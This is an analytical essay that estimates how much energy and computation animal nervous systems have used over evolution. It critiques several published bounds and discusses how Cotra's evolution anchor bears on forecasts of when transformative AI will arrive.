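The interval for the energy spent, 7 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ joules, comes from adding up the energy used by animals. The opposite approach starts with all the energy that reaches the Earth and subtracts whatever did not go to nervous tissue. Animals cannot use more energy than their food contains, and nearly all food comes from photosynthesis, so the energy available at each step from sunlight to neurons sets a ceiling on the energy used at later steps.

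### From sunlight to neurons

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. The air, ground and ocean reflect and absorb part of this, leaving 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts for living things. Photosynthesis stores 1% to 3% of that, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, as chemical energy.

Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues give a more detailed budget in *The Metabolic Rate of the Biosphere and its Components*. Plants, algae and microbes capture about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ watts of light but lose about nine-tenths of it when converting it to chemical energy. The remaining 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts is gross primary production. Photosynthetic organisms burn 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts of this themselves, leaving 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for animals, fungi and other life that cannot photosynthesise. Chemicals from the Earth's interior could supply microbes with only about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ watts more.

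By the figures used earlier for each group, the bodies of nonhuman animals use about 1.3 × 10¹³ watts. This can be checked against the work of Hoehler and colleagues, who collected more than 10,000 measurements of metabolism in over 2,900 species and found a mean resting rate of 0.012 watts per gram of carbon. At that rate, the 2 billion tonnes of carbon that Bar-On and colleagues found in animals would use 2.4 × 10¹³ watts. The lower figure is probably closer for animals at rest, because the measurements are mostly of mammals, birds, insects and fish, whereas much of the world's animal mass is crustaceans in cold water.

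| Level | Power today (watts) | Energy over 600 million years at today's rate (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10³³ |
| Light captured by photosynthesis | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10³¹ |
| Gross primary production | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10³⁰ |
| All non-photosynthetic life | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Nonhuman animals | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Their nervous systems | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

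Nervous systems therefore use about one joule for every 240,000 that arrive as sunlight, and one for every 400 that photosynthesis stores.

These totals assume that today's rates held throughout. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) reconstructs how those rates changed and estimates that photosynthesis has fixed 10¹¹ to 10¹² billion tonnes of carbon since life began. Burning a kilogram of that carbon releases about 32 million joules, so the total chemical energy is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³¹ joules. The central estimate of 6 × 10²⁷ joules for nervous systems is 0.02% to 0.2% of this.

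The food supply also makes the top of the interval for energy spent less likely than it was in the error calculation. That calculation included values as high as 80 billion tonnes of animals and 1.6 watts per kilogram. Together these would require 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts, more than is available to all non-photosynthetic life. If animals took all the energy available to such life and their nervous systems used 5.5% of it, the historical total would be about 5 × 10²⁸ joules, which is the top of the interval. But microbes eat much of the food, since they dominate the soil and the open ocean.

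### The Landauer limit

Turning a ceiling on energy into a ceiling on computation requires a minimum cost per operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E = kT ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the memory. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, as heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits at this limit could erase 7 × 10²¹ per second, the figure Carlsmith used as an upper limit on the brain's FLOP/s.

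Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, extends this reasoning from a single bit to a whole organism. He treats the organism as a device that turns sensor readings into actions, with some randomness. The least energy it needs depends on how far its entropy falls between the reading and the action. Responding in the same way to many different readings takes more energy than responding randomly, which can even recover energy. Wolpert therefore expects natural selection to favour behaviour that is precise where precision helps the animal to reproduce and noisy everywhere else. He also points out that the flow of sunlight limits how fast the biosphere can compute, and that the same limit applies to humanity as long as people stay on the Earth's surface.

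Some of the chemistry inside cells comes close to the Landauer limit. According to Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues showed in 2017 that attaching one amino acid to a growing protein takes less than ten times the minimum energy. At 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, a brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, about 7 million times the minimum for one bit. The results are compatible because a multiplication is a much larger task than attaching one amino acid.

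### Erdil's thermodynamic estimate

The AI researcher Ege Erdil used the limit to estimate how much computation evolution could have performed. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out his steps. He gave the Earth an energy budget of 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, which is the incoming sunlight minus the quarter to a third that the planet reflects. He first calculated the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, where it is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit:

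*4 × 10²⁴ joules a year ÷ 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit ≈ 10⁴⁷ bits erased a year*

He then made four reductions.

| Reason | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |
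| Total | 10 to 13 |

Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, a reduction of 11 orders of magnitude, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The full range of his reductions would give 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question he posted on the forum LessWrong, he called 10⁴⁵ "sufficiently big to be safe".

The reductions agree well with measurements, though they look like loose guesses. The first two combined imply that a FLOP uses between a million and a hundred million times as much energy as the Landauer limit, and the usual figures for the brain imply 7 million. The third leaves between 0.1% and 1% of the energy budget, and photosynthesis stores about 0.2% of it. Erdil's result is therefore close to what life would have computed if all the energy stored by photosynthesis had powered tissue as efficient as a human brain. That would be 4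 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP over a billion years.

This is very generous, because leaves, bacteria and muscles do no neural computing. Counting just the energy that nervous systems receive lowers the total to about 10⁴² FLOP, only ten times Cotra's estimate.

One reply to Erdil's post disputed the second reduction. It argued that a reliable switch needs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, more than 50 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, and that both brains and chips lose most of their energy in their wiring. On this view, the brain is already near the practical limit for a machine of its kind. As evidence, the reply cited a graphics card with 76 billion transistors switching 2.2 billion times a second on 450 watts, and put its energy use at about 200 times the minimum for a reliable switch. Those figures actually give 17 times, although the calculation assumes that every transistor switches on every tick,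 which makes the card look more efficient than it is. The objection concerns why the brain uses so much energy per FLOP, but it does not change that amount or Erdil's total.

### Ahuja and Schmidt's revision

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a lower and more informative ceiling. They reasoned that people convert energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, because most sunlight processes no information at all. A human's energy cost per FLOP could therefore replace the Landauer limit. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, uses the formula

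*FLOP = energy in the system ÷ energy per FLOP*

They calculated the energy per FLOP in two ways. Dividing the brain's power by its FLOP/s gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules at the usual figures. Dividing the whole body's power by the brain's FLOP/s, which they call the caloric approach, gives about 10⁻¹³ joules.

| Energy per FLOP based on | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
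| Landauer limit | 6 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Human brain | 2 × 10³⁶ | 9 × 10³⁷ | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Human body | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The proposed new upper bound is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If it were correct, Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be impossible, because all the sunlight of the past billion years could not have powered that much computation.

The bound fails a check against the sunlight Earth receives. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, the best guess for the brain corresponds to 1.7 × 10²⁴ joules, which Earth receives from the sun in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. The best guess for the body corresponds to the same amount of energy, and the upper bound from the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin corresponds to nearly the same amount. Ahuja and Schmidt seem to have rounded a year to 10⁷ seconds and then not multiplied by a billion years. Their highest figure for all of evolution, 6 × 10⁴⁶,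 is lower than the 10⁴⁷ that Erdil calculated for a single year before his reductions.

With the missing factor restored, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10³³ joules. That gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 4 × 10⁴⁶ at the body's. Computing Cotra's total would take about 2 × 10²⁷ joules at the brain's efficiency, or 500 years of the energy budget, so the total is well within the limit set by sunlight.

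A useful ceiling has to be based on a smaller energy flow than sunlight. The next table multiplies the energy available at each level over 600 million years by the brain's 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Level | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Light captured by photosynthesis | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Gross primary production | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| All non-photosynthetic life | 10⁴⁴ |
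| Nonhuman animals | 10⁴³ |
| Their nervous systems | 7 × 10⁴¹ |

Only the last figure is close to Cotra's. It is an estimate rather than a ceiling, because it depends on the share of energy that nervous tissue uses, which is uncertain. Every figure in the table would also rise or fall a hundredfold across Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s.

Ahuja and Schmidt worked on their estimate part-time for two months, published it as a draft, and warned that treating sunlight as if a brain had used it might be fundamentally flawed. They also noted that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Even a correct ceiling on what evolution computed would therefore not limit the energy needed to rerun it.

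### Counts of chemical events

Lloyd and Reilly, both at MIT, used the energy available to life to estimate how many "bio-ops", rather than FLOP, it has performed. A bio-op is a small molecular change with a biological function, such as a chemical bond forming or breaking. Strong bonds have energies of 1 to 3 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and weaker ones have a tenth of that or less. Dividing the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts from photosynthesis by these energies gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops a second. Over four billion years, life would have performed 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² of them.

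They wrote their paper after trying and failing to reproduce the results of Kurian (2025), *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*. Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, argues that earlier estimates were far too low because they counted only neurons. His group had found that protein fibres inside cells show superradiance at room temperature, meaning that many molecules share the energy of one photon and release it together unusually fast. He considers this a form of computing, with each fibre performing up to 10¹³ operations a second. Assuming 100 fibres in each cell of every plant, animal and fungus, he arrives at about 10⁴¹ operations a second, and no more than 10⁶⁰ in the history of the Earth. (His inputs multiply to about 7 × 10⁵⁸.) He quotes a total of 10⁴⁰ for neurons alone.

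Lloyd and Reilly say their total is about ten orders of magnitude above Kurian's lower bound and eight to ten below his upper bound. They attribute the lower bound to superradiance and the upper bound to an assumption that organisms devote all the energy in their mass, *E = mc²*, to computing. In Kurian's published paper, however, the upper bound of 10⁶⁰ comes from superradiance and the lower bound of 10⁴⁰ from ordinary neurons. The two sides disagree more about what counts as an operation than about any measurement.

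The energy supply is a stronger objection to Kurian's figure. Each excitation of a fibre takes an ultraviolet photon of about 4.4 electronvolts. If every operation needed a new photon, 10⁴¹ operations a second would require 7 × 10²² watts, about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian notes that reversible operations, which erase nothing, need not release any heat in principle. However, he also calculates that a human brain running its fibres at full speed would have to shed up to 10⁵ watts as it corrected errors. He considers this sustainable because it is small compared with the energy contained in the brain's mass, but a person gets only about 100 watts from food.

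A count based on DNA has the same problem. The earlier figure of 10³⁹ letters a second, for cells reading all their DNA at once, comes from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*. Kurian gives the energy of the bond that joins two letters as about 0.2 electronvolts. If reading each letter takes that much energy, reading 10³⁹ letters a second would take 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, nearly 200 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. Even if life used all of its 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts of chemical energy to read DNA, cells could read only about one letter in 100,000 at any time. Life therefore could not have performed the 10⁵⁶ operations that 10³⁹ letters a second would give over three billion years.

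Two other estimates show how much the result depends on what is counted. *Life's Energy and Information* reports an estimate by Gorshkov, who divided the power of photosynthesis by roughly the smallest amount of energy that can carry a bit at ordinary temperatures. In *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023) estimated only the information that living things transmit.

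| Estimate | What counts as one operation | Rate for all life (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurian | one operation of a protein fibre | 10⁴¹ |
| *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* | reading one letter of DNA | 10³⁹ |
| Gorshkov | processing one bit at the least possible cost | 10³⁵ |
| Lloyd and Reilly | one bond forming or breaking | 10³³ to 10³⁵ |
| Lingam and colleagues | transmitting one bit | 10²⁴ |

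None of these rates can be compared with FLOP/s. A brain's FLOP/s are the speed of a computer that could replace it, while a bio-op is a physical event in a cell, whether or not it contributes to a result. A cell that broke twice as many bonds for the same outcome would be counted as performing twice as many bio-ops. Lloyd and Reilly obtained their count by dividing power by the energy of a bond, so it is in effect a measure of energy in other units.

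Estimates of how many operations the brain performs depend on what is counted. Lloyd and Reilly multiply 10¹¹ neurons by 10 firings a second, 1,000 synapses and 10,000 released molecules, which gives 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second. Counting only the firing of neurons or synapses would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and counting only the information in the neurons' electrical pulses, a few times 10¹². If the brain matches a computer of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second works out to 10,000 bio-ops for each FLOP.

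Lloyd and Reilly also conclude that the brain accounts for at most a few percent of the body's bio-ops, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²² a second. That range requires all of the body's 100 watts to go directly into bio-ops, but they say only 1% to 10% does. At that fraction, the body performs 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ bio-ops a second, and the brain's share could be anything from 2% to 100%.

Counting one operation per electronvolt would also give computers far higher totals. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 4.5 million electronvolts, per FLOP, so each FLOP would count as 4.5 million operations. The gap of nine orders of magnitude between life's 10⁵⁰ bio-ops and Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP has no meaning, because it compares chemical events with arithmetic.

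### The energy needed by 10²⁵ neurons

Shulman and Bostrom's count of 10²⁵ neurons can also be checked against the energy supply. If each neuron used 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, as a human neuron does, together they would need 2.3 × 10¹⁵ watts. This is more than twice the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range for the energy that photosynthesis stores, and eight times the figure from Hoehler and colleagues. Photosynthesis captures slightly more light than this, but only a tenth of it becomes chemical energy, the form animals can use.

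Either the neuron count or the power per neuron must be too high. The table combines two neuron counts with three values for power per neuron.

| Neurons alive | At the human rate (watts) | At the honeybee rate (watts) | At the nematode rate (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (Shulman and Bostrom) | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹² |
| 5 × 10²³ (later counts) | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ |

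The human rate is too high with either count, because even with the lower count it would require slightly more than the 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts available to all non-photosynthetic life.

The higher count, 10²⁵ neurons, is still implausible if the honeybee or nematode rate replaces the human rate. At the honeybee rate, those neurons would use more than four times as much power as the entire bodies of all nonhuman animals. At the nematode rate, they would use nearly half of those animals' total power, well above the share that neurons use in almost any animal measured. At these two rates, the lower count gives between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² watts, a range that includes the direct estimate of 7 × 10¹¹ watts.

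The neurons would also weigh too much. Kurian assumes that a neuron contains a billionth of a gram of carbon, so 10²⁵ of them would contain 10 billion tonnes of carbon, five times as much as all the world's animals contain. A honeybee's neurons are smaller, with about a fifth as much carbon each, but 10²⁵ neurons of that size would still contain nearly as much carbon as all the world's animals.

The error has little effect on Shulman and Bostrom's result, because their range spans ten orders of magnitude and dividing the number of neurons by 10 to 50 lowers it by only 1 to 1.7 orders. The error matters when their count is converted into joules at the human rate. Over the billion years they assumed, the total would be 7 × 10³¹ joules, which is more than 10,000 times the central estimate for nervous systems and over twice the highest estimate of all the chemical energy that photosynthesis has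 stored.

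## Using the total to forecast the computation AI needs

Cotra used her figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP to estimate how much computation a developer would need to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. This makes sense only if human-designed training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Some critics argue that they are more efficient, and others that they are less.

### From a total to a date

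Cotra turned the total into a wide range of possible requirements. She took a probability distribution for evolution's computation, reflecting her uncertainty about the length of the period, the number of animals, the FLOP/s of a worm and the efficiency of AI designs compared with brains. She multiplied it by a second distribution, skewed towards lower values, with a median of one and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The result gives roughly even odds that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough and a substantial chance that far less would be enough.

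Cotra treated the lifetime anchor differently, raising it a thousandfold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because existing models already needed much more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would have put it below one of her other hypotheses, which assumes ordinary neural-network training. She thought this would be strange, because the evolution anchor is meant for people who expect training methods to work less well than that hypothesis assumes.

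| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain growing to adulthood, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain, trained by the methods of 2020 | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 20%, 30% and 15% |
| Genome anchor | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
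| Evolution anchor | All past nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no figure | 10% |

The horizon is how long a model has to act before anyone can judge the result, which could be seconds or years. Cotra set the weights by judgement. She put the chance that one of the hypotheses requiring less computation than the evolution anchor would work at 80%, and the chance that either the anchor or one of those hypotheses would work at 90%, which leaves 10% for the anchor itself. For the last 10%, she assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

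To turn the computation into dates, Cotra estimated when someone could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of her report, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost 10²⁴ dollars. Cotra expected better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets to make the computation affordable, but she set a limit on each. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a critical blog post, reports that she let better algorithms reduce this anchor's requirement by a factor of up to 100,000, computing become up to a million times cheaper, and a developer spend up to 1% of the United States' GDP.

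With the first two factors at their limits, the run would still cost about 10 trillion dollars. One per cent of GDP was about 200 billion dollars when the post appeared and would reach about 2 trillion by 2100 if the economy grew by 3% a year. The median requirement therefore remains slightly unaffordable, but much of the distribution lies below it. Taken alone, the evolution anchor gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2090 and barely more after that. The weighted mixture of all the hypotheses gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

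The evolution anchor can have only a limited effect on the forecast. It has a 10% weight and a 50% chance of being affordable by 2100, so it contributes five percentage points to the total for that year. Ruling it out completely would lower the total from almost 80% to almost 75%, and showing that it was certain to be affordable would raise the total by about the same amount.

Some readers gave the anchor more weight than Cotra did. Sempere found it particularly forceful because he accepted that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which Cotra's report as a whole was the second most common source people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own "inside view".

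### Reasons to expect a lower requirement

Ahuja and Schmidt describe the anchor as a soft upper bound, meaning that developers should need no more computation than evolution did, but conceivably might. Cotra likewise gave a 10% probability that they would need more. She thought a critic could defend 25%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

Two of her reasons concern waste. The number of animals in a habitat depends on how many it can feed, so populations were probably far larger than the evolution of intelligence required. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because chance events such as floods affect which animals live to breed.

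Another reason is that by 2020, AI programs using relatively little computation could already recognise objects and control movement, skills that evolution had taken hundreds of millions of years to refine. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP. By Cotra's count, past nervous systems performed that many in a hundredth of a second.

Ahuja and Schmidt saw the same kind of comparison as a reason for suspicion. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about as much computation as the world's nematodes perform in two seconds. If a given number of FLOP produced the same ability in both cases, GPT-4 should be able to do about as much as evolution achieved in two seconds, which is nothing. The comparison supports Cotra's claim that training is more efficient than natural selection, but it also undermines the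 anchor as a central estimate, because the anchor assumes that the two are about equally efficient.

Cotra's last reason was the size of the number, which was almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. A developer with that much computation could train a model over eight orders of magnitude larger than any that existed then, on far more data than existing trends implied it would need. Few experts had thought about training on that scale, so she saw little basis for being confident that it would fail.

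Chalmers argues that foresight gives people an advantage over evolution. In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. He adds that the advantage may vary from problem to problem, so these examples are evidence about intelligence but not conclusive.

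### The cost of simulating the surroundings

A simulated brain needs an environment to respond to. Sempere gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose training requires computing the state of the board as well as the network's moves. A rerun of evolution would likewise need to simulate a world for its animals to live in, and Cotra's sum does not include that computation.

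Jennifer Lin raised the same problem in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. She thought rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as evolution searched, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. The simulation could account for a significant fraction of the total computation, though she gave no figure and did not expect it to delay AI development. For the range of designs, she suggested calculating how much computation different search methods would need to find a human-like brain. Nobody knows how to specify that range, partly because the brain's network is more complicated than the artificial networks of 2020 and keeps changing during life.

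Sempere offered two possible worlds to simulate. At the low end is Minecraft, a video game whose world consists of blocks, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. At the high end is a whole planet with an atmosphere as detailed as in current weather simulations. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation the hardware for each would perform over evolutionary time, assuming a supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the weather simulation. The totals are 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the planet, both negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

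The weather figure is about a hundred times too high for that simulation, because the supercomputer ran below its peak speed and still simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes. Sempere mentioned a newer weather computer that runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 6 × 10³² FLOP, still less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total.

The totals are so low because they cover only a single, coarse world. If simulating the surroundings took as much computation as simulating the neurons, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the computation needed for a rerun would double, a trivial change on this scale. Each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would then get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, four times what Minecraft needs, which might be enough for large animals. But divided among Cotra's 10²¹ worms, 10²⁵ FLOP/s is only 10,000 FLOP/s each, which is very little for simulating a worm's body, the soil around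 it and the bacteria it eats. Giving every worm its own copy of Minecraft would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The size of the correction therefore depends on whether the smallest animals need detailed surroundings.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and argues that the simulation should include every relevant atom. During a person's life, the activity of neurons improves the brain directly, so it makes sense to count neurons for the lifetime anchor. Natural selection changes DNA, and an animal's neurons affect the next generation's DNA only by affecting whether the animal survives and breeds. Its heart, its gut and the weather affect that too, so on this view there is no reason to count only neurons.

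The post assumes one FLOP per second for each atom, 10²⁸ atoms in a person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The post prints 10⁷⁰, which does not follow from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt object that one FLOP per second is almost certainly too low, since every atom interacts with others. They also object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that many of the atoms were probably irrelevant. According to the post, there is little reason to think that developers will ever need this much computation, because they already have human brains to learn from.

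A simulated world only has to be detailed enough to reward the right animals. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could still produce human-level intelligence, and gave up. They could not decide how finely to model it, how much of the Earth to include or which periods to skip. They also noticed that relying on a guess about the smallest sufficient world would remove the anchor's appeal, which is that it rests on what evolution actually took.

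Cotra replied that a model would probably take more computation than its training environment. In the video-game research of the time, the AI player and the game took roughly similar amounts. A language model's environment is text, which takes almost no computation to supply. The objection therefore matters little for the way developers train models in practice, but it remains serious for an estimate that counts only neurons in a literal rerun of evolution.

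The central estimate of 6 × 10²⁷ joules for past nervous systems does not depend on how much computation a simulated world would need, because the weather and the soil were there anyway and animals did not have to fuel them with their food. By contrast, an atom-level rerun of evolution on the AI data centres of early 2026 would take 2 × 10⁴⁸ joules, about 600 trillion times the energy of all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 600 million years.

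### Whether Earth was lucky

Any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens. Because of this observation selection effect, which concerned Shulman and Bostrom, the existence of humans is weak evidence about whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, a second run of evolution with the same 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably not produce it.

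In his slides, Shulman illustrates the problem with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if all five open. You will hear that every lock opened within the hour, whether such locks typically take ten hours or ten thousand. The evolutionary equivalent of a lock is a hard step, a change so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman suggests the origin of life, sex and intelligence as candidates.

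Timing still gives some information about the number of hard steps. When several hard steps all succeed, they tend to divide the available time into intervals of similar length, including the one between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Shulman puts the Earth's age at 4.6 billion years and its remaining habitable time at about 1.1 billion. If there were many hard steps, the last one would probably have come closer to the end of the habitable period, so he concludes there were probably between zero and seven.

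The limit of seven is fairly soft. For *n* hard steps in a period of length *T*, the chance that at least *g* remains after the last one is

*(1 − g/T)ⁿ*

If *T* is 5.7 billion years and *g* is 1.1 billion years, the chance is 22% with seven steps and doesn't fall to 5% until there are fourteen.

Other intelligent animals provide a second kind of evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants descend from a flatworm-like ancestor and became fairly intelligent independently, so reaching their level from that ancestor seems relatively easy. Human intelligence could still have required luck later, between such animals and humans, although Shulman thinks there was probably no more than one hard step after the first primates. It could also have required luck earlier, if the ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible nervous system. In that case, the intelligence of all its descendants would depend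 on the same lucky event, and they would not count as independent evidence.

The conclusion also depends on which rule one uses to reason about one's own existence. In his calculations, Shulman treats Earth as a random sample from the planets that have civilisations. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more credence to theories that predict more observers in one's own situation. This strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the fossil record. But the rule has counterintuitive consequences of its own, and Shulman does not claim to settle which rule to use.

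Erdil tried to quantify the allowance for luck using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain. In the model's median scenario, a civilisation that expands through space arises on only one planet in 10²⁰, after about six hard steps. Multiplying Cotra's total by 10²⁰ would be wrong, because one long search is much more useful than many short ones, a point Erdil took from the AI researcher John Schulman.

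In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available, as long as success remains unlikely. With six steps, a search that ran about 2,000 times as long would make up for odds of one in 10²⁰. Hanson considers three to twelve steps plausible. The search would have to run about 5 million times as long with three steps and about 50 times as long with twelve. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would put the requirement between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

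Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. He argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, whereas evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago. The luck would then have come before the part of evolution that matters. This argument depends on Hanson's model and on the assumption that the important abilities are recent. Someone who thinks the vertebrate brain itself evolved by luck would reject it.

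As with the surroundings, the correction applies only to a rerun. However lucky the Earth was, its animals used the same amount of energy.

### A search that was not for intelligence

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence only sometimes does. Nematodes, the only animals in Cotra's total, have thrived for hundreds of millions of years with little intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review doubted that evolving Australia's marsupials was strictly necessary to produce the human brain, and regarded the total as relevant only as an extreme upper bound.

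Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the anchor's weight should fall from 10% to 3%. Most modern training uses gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of a model's adjustable numbers would improve the result, whereas an animal's death provides no such specific information about its genes.

Nobody has calculated how much computation a directed search would save, but parts of the total give a sense of scale. By the earlier estimate, the brains of nonhuman mammals and birds used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ joules over 200 million years. At the human brain's efficiency, that is about 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP, a fifteenth of Cotra's total. Leaving out every worm, insect and fish would therefore reduce the total by little more than one order of magnitude, because the larger brains of mammals and birds make up for their smaller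 numbers.

Following a single lineage would take far less computation. A population of 100,000 apes, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10 million years, would perform about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude below the anchor. This figure starts from an ape's brain, so it leaves out most of the design work. It also applies only if the engineer knows which lineage to follow, which is clear only in hindsight.

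A directed search also needs a good test of intelligence that takes little computation to run, and candidates may learn to pass the test without acquiring the general ability. Ahuja and Schmidt found it equally hard to say which quiet periods of evolution a rerun could skip, because nervous systems might have changed in important ways during them. These difficulties limit the savings, but they would have to be severe to cancel out the advantages of gradient descent, since models already learn many animal skills with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

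### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected biological anchors altogether. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argued that progress depends on new ideas that change what a given amount of computation can do. He compared forecasting by scaling up the algorithms of 2020 to expecting ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 on a large enough computer. He expected new ideas to bring AI much sooner than the anchors implied. Lin agreed that a more efficient approach might be necessary but thought it could take well over 30 years to find, so the same criticism can also support later dates.

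Astral Codex Ten's review illustrates the criticism with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. He notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to find when one will be that large. The prediction fails even if his measurements are sound, because a ship's size has nothing to do with whether it can reach space.

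Carl Shulman replied that new algorithms mostly follow from more computing power. Researchers fairly quickly find the best methods for the computers they have, and larger computers make further methods worth trying. If so, computation is a better guide to progress than ship size was to spaceflight. This supports using computation to measure progress, but it does not show that evolution's total is the right estimate of how much AI needs.

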